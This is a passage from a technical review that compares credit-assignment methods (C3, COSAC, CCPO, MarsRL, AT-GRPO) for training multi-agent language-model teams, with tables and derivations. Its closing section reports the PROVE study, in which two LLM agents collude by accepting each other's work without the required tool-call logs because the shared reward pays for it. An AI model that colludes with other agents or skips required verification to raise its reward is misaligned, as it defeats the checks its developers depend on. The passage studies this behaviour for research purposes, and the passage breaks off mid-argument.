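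Chen and colleagues call this offset the bias of deletion and prove that it is at most the product of two factors: how much the deletion changes what a later agent reads, and how much the expected reward can vary with what that agent reads. The first factor is almost always near its maximum, because a prompt with a plan in it always differs from one without. The size of the offset therefore depends mainly on whether the later agents do better or worse without the message.

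By the baseline lemma, the offset doesn't bias the policy gradient, but it can still add noise to each update. It also makes credits hard to compare between agents or problems, since each has its own offset.

Chen and colleagues measured the offset for the Reasoner in a three-agent team on 150 problems. They split the problems by how strongly the Reasoner's message affected the final answer and by whether its alternative messages led to different average rewards. The offset's average absolute value was 0.20 on the 52 problems where the message had an above-median effect and the rewards differed, and 0.135 on the other 98. Some of both averages is sampling error, which doesn't cancel when signs are ignored. With signs included, the average on the 52 problems was +0.02, so deleting the Reasoner helped on some problems about as much as it hurt on others.

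### Gradient noise when a router picks the answer

Ben-Gal and Tong measured noise in the weight updates themselves. Three agents, each a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with its own added weights, answer school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each agent writes four answers per problem, giving four sets of three answers, one from each agent. A router picks one answer from each set, and training uses only the grades of the picked answers. For the measurement, the researchers also graded the other answers so they could calculate each agent's exact contribution by removal.

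They froze three teams at an early and a late point in training and computed the updates that different signals would cause on the same answers. The table gives the average squared size of each signal's updates, relative to those from shared reward. Nearly all of that size is noise, since the average update accounts for less than 0.1% of it.

| Signal | After 25 training updates | After 150 |
|---|---|---|
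| Shared reward | 1 | 1 |
| Exact contribution by removal | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Over both points, the exact contribution had 0.37 times the noise of shared reward, so knowing it would help a lot. The doubly robust estimate is meant to improve on shared reward by estimating the exact contribution from the picked answers alone, but it is far noisier than shared reward. Winner-take-all has low noise but is biased.

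### Dividing by a small probability

The doubly robust estimate is the estimated removal credit that Ben-Gal and Tong also tested in their simulated systems. If *μ̂* is the predicted reward for answer *j*, *p* the router's probability of picking it and *G* the actual reward, the corrected prediction is

$$\hat g_j = \hat\mu_j + \frac{\mathbf{1}[j\text{ picked}]}{p_j}\,(G-\hat\mu_j)$$

Agent *i*'s estimated contribution is then the team's expected reward with the agent minus its expected reward without it:

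$$\hat\Delta_i = \sum_j p_j\,\hat g_j - \sum_{j\neq i} p_j^{-i}\,\hat g_j$$

Here *p*⁻ⁱ is the probability that the router would pick answer *j* if agent *i* were absent. In the first sum, multiplying by *p* cancels the division by *p*. In the second sum, the two probabilities differ, and their ratio can be very large.

Suppose the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.98 and agents 2 and 3 with probability 0.01 each. Without agent 1, it would pick each of the other two half the time, so the ratio for both is 50. All three answers are right, so agent 1's true contribution is 0, and the predicted reward is 0.6 for each answer. When the router picks agent 1, the estimate is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. When it picks agent 2 or 3, the correction of 0.4 is multiplied by 50 in the second sum, which becomes 0.6 + 50 × 0.4 = 20.6, and the estimate is 1 − 20.6 = −19.6. The average is 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 19.6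 = 0, which matches the true contribution, but about one rollout in 50 produces a very large update in the wrong direction.

A router becomes more confident in its choice of agent during training, so these ratios grow. This is why the relative noise rose from 1.90 to 15.4.

The hybrid signal keeps the correction in the first sum, where the division cancels, and drops it from the second:

$$X_i = G-\hat\mu_{\text{picked}} + \sum_j p_j\,\hat\mu_j - \sum_{j\neq i} p_j^{-i}\,\hat\mu_j$$

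The predictions in the last sum must not use agent *i*'s answers. In the example, the hybrid signal is 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = +0.4 whichever agent the router picks. This signal is wrong by 0.4 as a measure of agent 1's contribution, but the error comes entirely from the predictions for agent 1's teammates' answers, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average update correct.

The predictions need no trained model. Ben-Gal and Tong use the share of the other answers to the same problem that give the same final number. With these predictions, the hybrid signal's noise was 0.73 times that of shared reward overall, and 0.70 times on SVAMP, a second set of problems. With predictions from the router's own learned model, it was 1.10 times that of shared reward, so the benefit depended heavily on the predictions. The benefit was also small for the agent that the router picked most often, with a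 ratio of 0.93 after training.

Under GRPO's group normalisation, the hybrid signal was 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward. This is probably because the hybrid signal causes updates on problems where all four picked answers have the same grade. Shared reward gives those answers equal scores, so it causes no update. The hybrid signals might be 0.40, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.40, because the predictions vary slightly. Dividing by their standard deviation turns these tiny differences into advantages of 0, +1.22, −1.22 and 0, which cause a full-sized update. Many training systems use this division, so a developer can't assume that the hybrid signal will reduce noise in an existing GRPO setup.

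The doubly robust estimate works well if the router doesn't strongly favour any agent. When a router picks at random among nine agents, each has a probability of 1/9. If one is absent, the probability for each of the others rises to 1/8, which is only 1.125 times as high. In that setting, with predictions based on agreement, the estimate had 0.09 times the noise of shared reward for one role, compared with 0.54 times for the hybrid signal.

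Another option is to grade some of the unpicked answers. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the best use of a limited budget is to check a contribution more often if it has a large effect on the weights or a large expected error, and less often if checking it takes a lot of computation. On their recorded answers, with a budget for a quarter of the possible checks, this rule cut the error to 0.24 times that of random checking. That figure accounts for a first round of checks to estimate the errors.

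### Giving both runs the same luck

C3 continues each alternative with new random choices, so part of the measured difference between two plans is luck. In the earlier example, plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B succeeds 50% of the time. If each plan is run once, B beats A 20% of the time and A beats B 30% of the time. Measuring the difference in success rates with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 196 pairs of runs.

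If both runs could have exactly the same luck, plan A would succeed whenever plan B did, and also in another 10% of cases. The same precision would then take only 36 pairs of runs.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to single agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. A language model can choose each token, a word or part of a word, by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The paper's method, TWICE, saves these random numbers. When it substitutes another search query, it draws new numbers for that query and reuses the saved ones for everything that follows. It indexes the numbers by turn, line and position, so a longer or shorter query doesn't shift the later ones.

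Each run is still an ordinary sample from the model, so the credit stays right on average however well the two runs match. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_{\text{shared}}) = (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(D_{\text{independent}})$$

where *D* is the difference in reward and ρ measures how closely the outcomes of the two runs move together. In their tests ρ averaged 0.57, which leaves 43% of the variance. With a single random seed for the whole run instead of the indexed numbers, ρ was only 0.29, because the first difference in length put everything after it out of step.

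Surio and colleagues checked the credits against references that used 128 runs for each of 1,036 decisions. Among decisions with a clear effect, TWICE gave credit with the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a method that used independent random numbers and 31.8% for giving the whole run a single score.

Sharing helps most when a decision has little effect on the outcome. The model then tends to write the same continuation in both runs and the outcomes tie, whereas independent runs would often differ by chance. ρ was 0.72 for decisions with a negligible effect and 0.21 for those with the largest effects. The outcomes also match less closely when the tools are unpredictable. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, ρ fell to 0.36.

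None of these experiments used a team. The method would extend naturally to one, since the coder and the reviewer could reuse their random numbers after the planner writes a new plan. This would help less the more the new plan changes the program. If the coder writes a completely different program, the two runs soon have little in common, and the credit is about as noisy as with independent runs.

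## Training runs that compare shared reward with derived credit

More accurate credit doesn't guarantee better training. In the simulated teams, large differences in credit error led to only modest differences in learning. Chen and colleagues, Deshmukh and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ben-Gal and Tong tested the effect on training directly by training the same team of language models once with the team reward and once with derived credit. In every comparison below, the credit comes from team rewards, with no separate score for an agent's work.

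### C3 on a two-agent mathematics team

Chen and colleagues trained their Reasoner and Actor on 7,500 mathematics problems, making five passes through the set. Both roles shared the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and no message could exceed 512 tokens. They compared C3, which re-runs the team from alternative messages, with MAGRPO and with MAPPO, an older method that trains a critic to predict the team reward. They trained five teams with each method, using different random seeds.

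Every method had eight scored answers per problem. For MAGRPO and MAPPO these came from eight separate runs, each with its own plan. For C3 they came from two plans, with four solutions to each.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 3.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |
| C3 minus MAGRPO, in points | +8.28 | +2.67 | +0.26 | +0.09 |
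| 95% interval | +7.48 to +9.08 | −0.80 to +6.13 | −0.19 to +0.70 | −0.33 to +0.51 |

The evidence for C3's advantage in this experiment comes from MATH500, where the gap of 8.28 points is about 41 of the 500 problems. That gap is far larger than the variation between seeds, and it remains significant after a correction for testing four benchmarks (p < 0.001). AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the gap there is less than one problem. The other two benchmarks are easy enough that the untrained model already scores close to the maximum.

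The token limit probably explains much of this. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per message and trained one team with each method. With this limit, the untrained team scored 88.5% on MATH500, higher than the C3 teams scored after training with the 512-token limit. (The comparison is approximate, because the 512-token tests always took the model's most likely next token, while the 2,048-token tests sampled.) Many of the errors in the main experiment may therefore have come from running out of tokens, and the C3 teams may have learned mainly to finish within the limit.

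With the longer limit, C3 scored 89.5% on MATH500 and MAGRPO scored 89.0%, a gap of two or three problems. C3's largest lead was on AMC23, where it scored 81.1% compared with 76.9%, a difference of less than two of the benchmark's 40 problems. MAGRPO was slightly ahead on Minerva-Math. Each method had only one training run, so these figures don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

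The MAGRPO scores come from a copy of the model saved at step 250. Later in the run, the model drifted far from its starting point and kept writing until it reached the token limit, and its final MATH500 score was 1.9%. MAGRPO did not collapse like this in any of the five runs with the shorter limit, where its MATH500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A single collapse is a reason to watch for instability under shared reward, but it isn't enough to show that C3 is more stable.

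C3 used less text because it generated ten messages per problem instead of 16. In the experiment with the longer limit, C3 used 120.0 million training tokens, 37% fewer than MAPPO's 191.9 million. MAGRPO used 213.6 million. Chen and colleagues also tested a third agent that checked the answer, using the 512-token limit. C3 again had the highest score on MATH500 and used 40% fewer tokens than MAGRPO.

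### Why C3 might have helped

Less noise in the credit is not an obvious explanation for the MATH500 gain. Suppose an agent writes *n* alternatives for a problem and the team tries each one *c* times. The noise in the agent's average update for that problem is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{S+\sigma^2/c}{n-1}$$

where *S* is the variance of the alternatives' true values and σ² is the variance between runs of the same alternative. (This assumes that the size of a message's weight change is unrelated to its reward.) The measurements on the untrained two-agent team give *S* = 0.077 and σ² = 0.092.

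For the Reasoner, the noise is (0.077 + 0.092)/7 = 0.024 with eight plans tried once each, and about four times as high, 0.077 + 0.023 = 0.100, with two plans tried four times each. C3 credits each plan more accurately, but this doesn't make up for having only two plans to learn from.

The Actor gets a less noisy signal under C3, which compares each solution only with other solutions to the same plan and so removes the variance between plans. With two groups of four solutions, the noise is 0.092/6 = 0.015, about a third less than under MAGRPO.

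C3 also trains the model on a higher proportion of solutions, which make up four fifths of its messages, compared with half under MAGRPO. Because both roles share their weights and each update averages over all the tokens in a batch, C3 puts more emphasis on writing the final answer. That could matter a great deal when an answer has to fit into 512 tokens. A shared-reward run with the same mixture of plans and solutions would show how much of the gain comes from the credit itself.

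The comparison with MAPPO has a similar problem. MAPPO's critic may explain its lower scores, but its implementation also divides each advantage by message length, which C3's doesn't.

### COSAC on science questions

Deshmukh and colleagues trained four small Qwen3 models, each with 0.6 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. The agents answered in turn, and each could read the earlier agents' reasoning and answers. The researchers picked ten questions on which the untrained agents disagreed and had room to improve. Each training run used only one of these questions, repeated for 25 updates with eight rollouts per update. The results therefore measure how quickly a team learns to answer one question, not how well it would do on new ones.

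The team reward combined two scores. The individual score was the share of agents that chose the right answer. The consensus score was the same, except that it fell to zero when the team's most common answer was wrong. If one agent was right and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, the individual score was 0.25 and the consensus score was 0.

COSAC, which fits a model of the team reward to estimate credit, is easy to apply here because each agent's output reduces to one of five actions: the letters A to D, or no answer. The table shows the average reward over training and the final reward, with standard errors.

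| Team reward | MAGRPO, average | COSAC, average | MAGRPO, final | COSAC, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.663 ± 0.022 | **0.721** ± 0.029 | 0.838 ± 0.043 | **0.910** ± 0.039 |
| Equal mixture | 0.689 ± 0.019 | **0.747** ± 0.012 | 0.897 ± 0.047 | **0.925** ± 0.028 |
| Individual | 0.738 ± 0.006 | **0.757** ± 0.023 | **0.922** ± 0.027 | 0.903 ± 0.038 |

Deshmukh and colleagues measure training regret as one minus the average reward. With the consensus score, COSAC's regret was 17% lower than MAGRPO's. If the two methods' average rewards are independent, the difference between them is about 1.6 standard errors with the consensus score, about 2.6 with the equal mixture, and less than one with the individual score. HA-GRPO, which adds reweighting to the shared reward, had a lower average reward than MAGRPO in all three cases.

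In one rollout, four agents answered a question about which material would spread out to fill a larger container. The correct answer was A, air. The agents answered A, D, D and A, which earned a team reward of 0.5. MAGRPO gave each agent an advantage of −0.016 because 0.5 was close to the group's average. COSAC gave them, in the same order, +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, so only the two agents that answered correctly got positive credit.

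The credit depends only on the answer letter. The agent that got +0.040 also wrote that only a solid expands to fill space, which contradicts its own answer. A training run on one question can't show whether rewarding such reasoning does harm.

COSAC's lead was smallest with the individual score, even though that reward is exactly a sum of separate contributions, as COSAC's model assumes. This is likely because the team reward is already fairly informative in this case, since an agent that switches to the right answer adds 0.25. With the consensus score, a right answer may earn nothing because the other agents are wrong. Developers could check each letter against the answer key, which would give every agent an exact score without any credit estimation.

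### COSAC on programming tasks

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained a programming team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser. Each agent was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its own added weights. The team reward was the share of unit tests that the final program passed. The researchers used ten short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark and three random seeds, with 30 updates and 12 rollouts per update.

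Plans and programs can't be reduced to a handful of letters, so COSAC groups similar outputs. A small language model with fixed weights turns each output into a list of numbers, and COSAC sorts these lists into four to eight groups per agent. It then fits a model that predicts the test score from the groups and from pairs of groups from different agents. Two plans in the same group count as the same action, so this model can't distinguish between them if one is slightly better.

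COSAC's average reward over training was 0.948 and MAGRPO's was 0.867. COSAC's training regret was therefore 0.052, 61% lower than MAGRPO's 0.133. One task, converting degrees to radians, accounts for 81% of the gain. COSAC averaged 0.964 on it and MAGRPO averaged 0.305. Without that task, the reduction in regret is 24%. Over all ten tasks, COSAC was ahead on four, tied on two and behind on four.

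The difference in average reward had a p-value of 0.051. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the test treats 30 runs as independent although each task appears in three of them. Deshmukh and colleagues call the test exploratory for this reason. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 pairs of runs, so any benefit in those pairs could only have been in speed.

Different learning rates complicate any comparison of how fast COSAC and MAGRPO learn. Deshmukh and colleagues set COSAC's rate four times as high as MAGRPO's because COSAC's advantages in a team of four are about a quarter as large. With plain gradient steps, the higher rate would make the two methods' steps about equal. But AdamW, the optimiser they used for the science questions, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so smaller advantages hardly shrink the steps. If the programming runs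 also used AdamW, COSAC took steps about four times as large as MAGRPO's. MAGRPO might have done much better on the degrees-to-radians task at the higher rate.

### CCPO and the reward for not being removed

CCPO, the method of Li and colleagues, compares a team's result with its result when one agent is missing. If *R* is the team's reward and *R*₍₋ᵢ₎ is the reward without agent *i*, the agent's raw credit is

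$$\Delta_i = R - R_{-i}$$

In their teams of a Thinker and a Solver, removing the Thinker means that the Solver answers from the problem alone. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets:

| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

There is no equivalent for the Solver, because a team without a Solver gives no answer. The Solver's reward combines the team's result with the result the Solver gets when working alone.

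Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, and that it reduces noise if the solo result is a better baseline than zero. But GRPO already subtracts the group's mean score, so the solo result should be compared with that mean instead of zero. Suppose four rollouts on one problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and four separate solo attempts score 1, 0, 1 and 0. Shared reward gives the Thinker advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting the solo scores gives removal credits of 0, +1, −1 and 0, which already average zero, so subtracting their mean doesn't change them. The reasoning in the first rollout led to a right answer but gets no credit, because an unrelated solo attempt also succeeded.

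Averaging the four solo scores would avoid this, but the same number, 0.5, would then be subtracted from every rollout, and subtracting the group's mean would cancel it. The Thinker would get the same advantages as under shared reward. With this kind of normalisation, the raw removal credit is therefore shared reward plus some noise. Li and colleagues also reshape the credit before normalising it, so their actual signal may behave differently. Any benefit could also come from the Solver's reward.

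They trained on the same 7,500 problems as Chen and colleagues and tested on five benchmarks. Some comparisons used GRPO and others GSPO, a related method that clips updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of problems. A positive number means the team trained with CCPO solved more problems than the one trained with shared reward.

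| Team | MATH500 (500) | Gaokao2023 (385) | MinervaMath (272) | AMC23 (40) | AIME25 (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | +5 | −9 | +3 | +6 | not reported | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +8 | +3 | +10 | +4 | not reported | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | +11 | +8 | +4 | −5 | −1 | +17 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | +7 | −5 | +3 | +4 | −2 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSPO | +7 | +3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
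| Olmo 3 7B, GSPO | −13 | +2 | +6 | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Olmo 3 7B with Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSPO | −1 | −3 | +6 | +3 | +1 | +6 |

CCPO was ahead in 20 of the 33 comparisons, shared reward was ahead in ten, and three were ties. Some gaps that look large as percentages amount to only a few problems. On AMC23, the smallest Qwen team scored 35% with CCPO and 20% with shared reward, a difference of six problems. The larger Qwen2.5 team scored 45% with CCPO and 57.5% with shared reward, a difference of five.

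MATH500 gives the most reliable comparison. CCPO scored higher there with all four GRPO teams, but the largest gap, 13 problems, favoured shared reward. Even a gap of 11 problems would be statistically significant only if the two teams' results differed on about 31 problems or fewer. Two separately trained teams that each get about a quarter of the problems wrong could easily differ on more than that. The tables also have no error bars for variation between training runs.

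In some teams, training itself made far more difference than the choice of signal. The Qwen3 team went from 46.4% to 78.0% on MATH500 with shared reward, a gain of 158 problems. CCPO reached 79.4%, seven problems more than shared reward.

CCPO also used more compute, because the solo attempts require extra answers and grading, and Li and colleagues say they did not match compute. With the same resources, the shared-reward teams could have run more rollouts, which would have made their updates less noisy. The results are consistent with a small benefit from CCPO, but they don't show that the benefit would remain with equal compute. Li and colleagues conclude that role-specific credit can be useful, not that it is always better.

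### Routed teams of three and nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong preregistered the predictions and analysis for their training tests of routed teams, which guards against choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results.

With three agents, training showed no reliable difference between any of the signals. With nine, the agents learned faster from a form of removal credit than from shared reward (p = 0.000075). This form of credit also worked at twice the highest learning rate that worked for shared reward.

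These results fit both the theory and the measurements on frozen models. With three agents, the best practical signal reduced noise about as much as 37% more rollouts would. With nine agents and a router that picked at random, one signal reduced noise for the role tested about as much as 11 times as many rollouts would.

The nine agents never read one another's answers, but they affected one another's chances of selection, so an agent's contribution still depended on who else was in the team. Removing an agent left the other eight answers unchanged, so Ben-Gal and Tong could estimate the effect without generating new text. In a pipeline, removing the planner would change the program, the review and the final result. The nine-agent test is good evidence that less noisy credit speeds up training, but it doesn't show that a nine-stage pipeline could get such credit as easily.

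### Why C3 wins in one comparison and loses in another

C3 beat MAGRPO in the experiments of Chen and colleagues and lost to it in those of Deshmukh and colleagues. On the ARC questions, C3 had the lowest average reward of the four methods under all three scoring schemes: 0.564 with the consensus score, 0.629 with the mixture and 0.615 with the individual score. The two groups tested different tasks and model sizes, and they also allocated C3's budget very differently.

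Chen and colleagues arranged the runs as a tree, so every score helped assign credit to both agents, and C3 needed no more scores than MAGRPO.

Deshmukh and colleagues instead gave each of the four agents its own re-run, so every original rollout needed five scores, one for the rollout and four for the re-runs. To keep the total close to MAGRPO's eight, they reduced C3 to two original rollouts per update, which required ten scores. C3 had slightly more scores than the other methods, but it had few original rollouts to learn from, and each alternative had only one continuation.

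The table shows what each method used per problem and update. The message counts follow from the settings, assuming a re-run replaces one agent's message and all later ones.

| Experiment | Method | Results scored | Messages written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, mathematics | MAGRPO | 8 | 16 |
| Two agents, mathematics | C3 | 8 | 10 |
| Four agents, science questions | MAGRPO | 8 | 32 |
| Four agents, science questions | C3 | 10 | 28 |
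| Four agents, science questions | COSAC | 8 | 224 |

COSAC generates a large number of messages because of its continuations. For each four-message rollout, it draws four continuations after each message except the last. Each continuation has three messages after the first agent, two after the second and one after the third, which adds 4 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 24 messages to the original four. Deshmukh and colleagues count only scores in the budget, so these messages are left out, and COSAC generates eight times as much as C3 in their comparison. Chen and colleagues also count tokens and report a saving.

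Arranging the runs as a tree would not fully solve C3's problem with four agents. With two alternatives for every message, a tree needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 scores per problem for four agents and 1,024 for ten. Eight scores are enough for alternatives at only three points, which leaves one of the four agents with nothing to compare. C3's good result with two agents is therefore weak evidence about longer chains, and its poor result with four agents is partly due to using separate re-runs.

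### Team size, interaction and the cost of a reward

Team size explains some of these results. The theory predicts the contrast between three and nine routed agents, and it makes COSAC's modest gains with four agents plausible. But C3's large gain came from a team of two, where teammates add little noise. This is another reason to suspect that the token limit or the mixture of training messages contributed.

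Interaction between agents affects how much derived credit helps and how hard it is to compute. On the science questions, COSAC helped more when the other agents could cause a right answer to go unrewarded. In the programming team, each agent's work depended on what came before, so COSAC had to add terms for pairs of agents and generate new continuations. Parallel agents avoid most of this work because their answers already exist, so the routed team is one of the easiest settings for derived credit.

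The cost of scoring a result determines whether the extra work is worthwhile. Let *r* be the cost of one score, measured in messages of average length. COSAC's eight rollouts on a science question cost 8*r* + 224, and an ordinary rollout costs *r* + 4. For the same money, a developer could therefore run

$$\frac{8r+224}{r+4}$$

ordinary rollouts under shared reward. If scoring is free, that is 56 rollouts instead of eight. If a score costs as much as ten messages, it is about 22, and if it costs as much as 100 messages, it is about ten.

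Checking a letter against an answer key or running a few unit tests on a short program takes little compute. The fairest comparison in both of COSAC's language-model experiments would therefore have been with MAGRPO given about seven times as many rollouts, which Deshmukh and colleagues did not test. Where each score is expensive, COSAC's extra text adds little to the total cost, and the money saved by using shared reward instead would pay for only one or two more rollouts.

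## Training runs that give each agent its own quality score

Teams trained with a separate score for each agent often do much better than they did before training, but so do teams trained on the team reward alone, such as the Qwen3 team of Li and colleagues. To show that the separate scores helped, researchers have to train the same team once with them and once without, and few have done so.

The scores range from comparisons with an answer key to a language model's opinion. The easiest to check come first.

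### MarsRL and the shared answer key

In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a team with three roles. A Solver writes a solution to a problem, a Verifier looks for errors in it, and a Corrector revises the solution if the Verifier reports any. Training allows a second round of checking and revision, so a run has up to five steps. One 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plays all three roles.

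Each role has its own reward. The Solver and the Corrector get a positive reward if their answer matches a reference answer. The Verifier gets one if it accepts a solution with the right answer or reports errors in a solution with a wrong one.

A team reward would use the same reference, but only to check the final answer. The per-agent scores use it at up to five points in the run, so they need no rubric or judge. However, they check only whether answers match the reference, so a Verifier gets a negative reward for pointing out faulty reasoning in a solution that reaches the right answer.

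Liu, Du and colleagues argue that a single reward for the whole run would mislead the Verifier. Suppose the Solver is right, the Verifier wrongly reports an error, and the Corrector still returns the right answer. Under a team reward, the Verifier gets the same reward for the false report as it would have for a correct verdict.

The Verifier did not earn that reward by judging accurately, but the false report did the team no harm on that run. Over many runs, shared-reward training would penalise false reports to the extent that they lead the Corrector to change right answers to wrong ones. The Verifier's own reward instead teaches it to judge solutions accurately, which is a slightly different goal.

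For example, suppose the Corrector spoils 10% of the right solutions it revises and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. If a solution has a 40% chance of being wrong, reporting an error raises the team's chance of success by 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.02. But the Verifier's own reward favours accepting the solution, because it is probably right. At these rates of spoiling and repair, the two rewards conflict whenever the chance of an error is between one third and one half.

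The ablations vary which roles' outputs the model trains on. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts at each benchmark, for the Solver alone and for the whole team.

| Outputs used for training | AIME2025, Solver | AIME2025, team | BeyondAIME, Solver | BeyondAIME, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Solver's only | 89.5% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Verifier's and Corrector's only | 90.4% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
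| All | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

The paper's headline gain on AIME2025, from 86.5% to 93.3%, compares the untrained Solver working alone with the trained team. The untrained team scored 85.6%, because checking and correction slightly lowered the untrained model's score. After training, those two steps raised the Solver's score by 2.2 points on AIME2025 and 3.6 points on BeyondAIME.

The trained Verifier and Corrector also helped Solvers that had not trained with them. With DeepSeek V3.1 as the Solver, accuracy on AIME2025 rose from 86.2% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that both agents learned useful skills.

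Training only on the Solver's outputs produced 5.2 points of the team's 7.7-point gain on AIME2025, but only 2.7 points of its 10.5-point gain on BeyondAIME. The Solver improved more from training on the other two roles than from training on its own. Liu, Du and colleagues link this to longer reasoning. The model's average response as Solver grew from 19,000 tokens to 28,000 when it trained only as Verifier and Corrector, and to about 23,000 when it trained only as Solver.

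These results show that the Verifier and the Corrector need training, but they don't show that each needs its own reward. No run rewards every role only for the final answer. Such a control would also need a different way to choose training examples, because MarsRL uses the individual scores to choose them. It favors wrong solutions for the Verifier and accurate error reports for the Corrector, which worked better on AIME2025 than choosing at random.

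### AT-GRPO and its local rewards

AT-GRPO, the method in *Stronger-MAS*, keeps the team reward and adds a local reward for each agent. Agent *i*'s reward at turn *t* is

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

with α set to 1 in the experiments, without tuning. At each turn, the agent writes four candidate messages from the same prompt. The system compares their rewards and continues the run with the best one, so the local reward also affects what the teammates read.

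A program computes every local reward. Most of them give 20% of their weight to basic requirements such as a valid format, and the rest to a score specific to the task:

| Task | Team reward | Main part of the local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Share of trusted tests passed | Coder: the same share. Tester: whether a known correct program passes its tests |
| Mathematics | Final answer is right | Reasoner: its own answer is right |
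| Plan-Path, finding a route on a grid | Progress towards the goal | Planner: its move is on a shortest path. Tool agent: the distance to the goal doesn't grow |
| Sokoban, pushing boxes onto targets | Share of boxes on targets | Planner: its move doesn't trap a box. Tool agent: the boxes get no farther from the targets |

Some of these scores add little information beyond the team reward. If the coder's program passes a share *p* of the tests, the coder gets a team reward of *p* and a local reward of 0.8*p* plus up to 0.2 for code that compiles and runs, so most of the local reward repeats the team reward. The tester's score adds new information because it measures the quality of the tests directly instead of through the coder's program.

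In Plan-Path, the planner's score contains a large part of the solution, since the program that computes it already has the shortest paths. The tool agent's score is cruder. It measures distance along rows and columns and ignores walls, so a necessary detour can lose reward. It also rewards every turn on which the distance doesn't grow, so an agent that steps away from the goal and back is rewarded for the return step. Potential-based shaping would cancel that reward.

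*Stronger-MAS* includes a run that is almost a control with only the team reward. In this outcome-only run, the team reward is 1 if the agents solve the task and 0 otherwise, and the local reward checks only the format of each agent's output. The table compares this run with one using the full reward, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for both agents.

| Task | Untrained team | Outcome-only training | Training with the full reward |
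|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Sudoku | 72.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Plan-Path | 71.0% | 89.0% | 93.0% |

(The untrained results come from the paper's main table. Its ablation table lists those for Sokoban and Sudoku the other way round.)

Outcome-only training produced 77 of the 80 points gained on Sokoban, 18 of the 22 on Plan-Path and the whole gain on Sudoku. The detailed rewards were therefore nearly unnecessary on these tasks, even though the planner's score in Plan-Path revealed good moves. The small remaining advantage on Sokoban and Plan-Path may not come from the local rewards at all, because the outcome-only run also lost the part of the team reward given for partial progress.

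The untrained teams already solved at least 16% of the tasks, so training seldom needed the local rewards to find a first success. A quality score might matter more for a team that almost always fails. The control also leaves out coding and mathematics, so it doesn't test the effect of the tester's score. Training improved coding accuracy only slightly. With a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each role, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 33.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 17.6% to 18.1% on CodeContests.

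The paper also compares AT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on the same kind of team. The two methods differ in how they group and sample messages, not in the reward, so the comparison doesn't test the team reward. Ordinary GRPO reached only 30% on Sokoban and lowered the CodeContests score from 17.6% to 10.3%. The paper attributes this to GRPO's grouping, which after the first turn compares messages written from different histories.

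Training the agents together mattered far more than the detailed rewards. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Plan-Path, two agents trained separately solved 11.0% and 14.5% of tasks alone and 16.0% as a team, while two agents trained together solved 96.0%. The separately trained agents had not learned to use each other's output, so improving each agent's own work was not enough.

### PROVE and rewards for evidence

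*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the team reward encourages behaviour the developer doesn't want. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes its own task and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. In the main setting, however, the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode, and a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000, so the rule requires them to reject.

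Both agents receive the same game reward, which is 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was right. Because the agents get about 87% of their tasks right, accepting without a log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. With this feedback in memory, the Qwen3.6-27B model starts to break the rule after a few episodes, even without any change to its weights. Before training, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes. Luo and colleagues call this collusion.

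Derived credit can't solve this problem, because it follows the same game reward with less noise. An extra penalty for accepting wrong work would have to be very large. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and +1. If the work is right with probability *p*, accepting without evidence still pays better whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

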